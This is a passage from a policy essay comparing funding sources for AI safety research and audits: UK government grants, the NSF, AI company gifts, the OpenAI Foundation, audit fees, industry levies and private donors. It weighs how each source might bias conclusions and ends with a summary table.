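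Government money is exposed to politics and changes of plan. In February 2026, UK AISI said that the next round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. The extra £120 million shows that the government still supported the institute, but researchers who had planned on the summer round can no longer count on it.

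Ministers also want people to use AI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the Alignment Project as "encouraging trust and public confidence in AI". That is a respectable aim, but a government that is putting the latest models into public services would find it awkward if research showed that nobody should trust them.

The main American grant programme for AI safety drew on private money. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would be 46% of the total if the $10.9 million includes it. The programme is now archived. According to Granted AI's *DARPA NSF AI Forge RFI*, a later plan by the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, called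 AI Forge, was expected to offer grants of about $750,000 to $3 million, but only to universities, so independent nonprofits would be ineligible.

### AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation

AI companies help pay for some of this government work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million, and says the money doesn't influence the selection process. The guidance for applicants, however, allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. Both statements can be true if OpenAI, which joined after the applications were submitted, chose not to use that right. Removing the right would be a firmer safeguard.

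The British government set aside £165 million in its autumn budget for protection against biological dangers from AI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, says the programme will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution may be worth more than the government's. Credits cost a company less than the same amount in cash, because the company sets their price, and the programme's staff could find it hard to do without them once they had built their tools on those models.

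Companies also pay individuals. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a six-month programme with stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Donors can match the stipend, but they can't provide the same access to the models. But a fellow who hopes to work at OpenAI afterwards might avoid topics that would embarrass the company.

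The OpenAI Foundation could soon give more than any of these programmes. Its work on what it calls AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The foundation expects to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the longer term.

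Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares AI with fire and electricity. Early electrical systems killed people, and some cities considered giving them up. Instead, societies developed insulated wires, safety codes and independent testing. The history is good, but in each of his examples people keep the technology and build protection around it. That approach would also suit a foundation whose wealth is in OpenAI shares. He also calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, but if the foundation pays them, they will face the same questions about OpenAI that METR's critics ask about Anthropic.

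### Fees, levies and small donations

Companies could pay for their own inspections, as they pay accountants to check their books, but an auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an honest but harsh report creates a 30% chance that the company will replace the auditor, the report reduces the auditor's expected revenue by $3 million. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

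METR works without a fee. Another option is for rival companies to inspect each other. Survival and Flourishing Corp, SFF's sister body, offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between AI companies, focused on security before a model's release. Google's engineers, for example, would have a strong reason to look hard for a flaw at OpenAI. But they might also exaggerate it or learn trade secrets, and two companies that inspect each other could agree to be lenient.

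Under a levy, AI companies would pay for audits without choosing the auditors. The law would make every large AI company pay into a fund, and a public body would appoint auditors and pay them from it. A company would pay the same whether the report was harsh or favourable. The US Congress did something similar in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, when it created a board to inspect auditors and made listed companies pay for it. Even a 0.5% charge on OpenAI's February 2026 investment round alone would have raised nearly as much as the field's main funders gave in 2025.

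The auditors' budget would then grow with the industry they inspect, so they would have some reason to want it to grow. Companies would also lobby over the rate and over who ran the fund. And a levy could make self-perpetuation worse, because it would keep paying for inspections until legislators repealed it, even if the danger had gone. A law that expired after five years unless legislators renewed it would deal with that, but each renewal would bring another lobbying fight.

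An organisation funded by small donors is the hardest for anyone to control, since its donors rarely all leave at once. But small donors give little: the 2,171 people who gave to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025 contributed about $690 each, and it would take nearly 600,000 such donors to replace Coefficient's giving that year. They also have less time than a professional grantmaker to check an organisation's claims. An organisation that raised most of its money by email would have more reason to exaggerate the danger than one that had to convince Coefficient's staff, so critics of alarmism have reason to be wary of relying on small donors.

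### The case for donor money

The best argument for private donors is that they paid for this work when nobody else would, as in the early years of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. METR used donors' money to develop an approach that AI companies later adopted. If donors had waited for a neutral funder, governments would have had far fewer trained people to hire when they became interested in AI risk in 2023.

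Donors can also decide quickly on small or urgent grants. Longview and SFF's speculators can do so within days or weeks, while AISI took almost seven months from opening the Alignment Project to announcing its awards. This advantage mostly disappears for larger grants, since SFF's main round is no quicker than the Alignment Project.

Above all, donors can pay people to criticise both companies and governments. No AI company would fund MIRI to argue that the company should stop its work, and a minister courting AI investment would find such a grant hard to defend. Tallinn has funded MIRI even though he owns part of Anthropic. A researcher who depends on a company for her salary, or on a ministry for her budget, would need more courage to say the same things than one of Tallinn's grantees would.

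This argument is a strong answer to the suggestion that only a wish to spread fear could explain the funding. It also works against leaving the work entirely to companies or the state, because neither would reliably pay for criticism of itself. It does not resolve the complaints about concentration, the selection effect or donors' shares. Donors also have no obvious reason to fund their own critics.

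The claim that nobody else will pay is also weaker than it was. The British government and the OpenAI Foundation now fund ordinary alignment research too, but still almost nobody funds opposition to them. The defence is therefore strongest for grants that would embarrass other funders, and Coefficient Giving doesn't make all of those. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Coefficient estimates that it can typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar for AI safety. That estimate is part of an appeal for money, but if it is roughly right, good projects are underfunded because they don't suit one donor.

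An organisation's best protection is to combine funders who would welcome different answers. If a third of its income came from a worried donor, a third from a government and a third from a levy, a funder that disliked a report could withdraw no more than a third of the income. The funders would have to decide separately, though, because if one committee controlled the pooled money, a single decision could cut off all of it.

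| Who pays | Conclusion that would suit the payer | How easily the money can stop | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donors | The danger is serious and their grantees are reducing it; if they own AI shares, also that their company is careful | At the next renewal, for any reason | Many grants, but the donors' shareholdings only in part |
| Small donors | The danger is urgent and a modest gift helps | Gradually, as people lose interest | Usually totals, not names |
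| Governments | The danger is under control and people can trust AI | At a budget, or when officials cancel a round | Budgets, terms and the projects chosen |
| AI companies, by gift | The remaining risks are manageable and the models are fit to sell | Whenever the company likes, along with access to its models | What the company or recipient announces |
| OpenAI Foundation | Society can adapt while OpenAI keeps growing | If its priorities change or OpenAI's shares fall | Programme totals, with details of grants promised |
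| A company, by audit fee | The company passes | When the company hires another auditor | Whatever the contract allows |
| All large AI companies, by levy | The industry passes, though no company can withhold its share | Only if the law changes or expires | Whatever the law requires |
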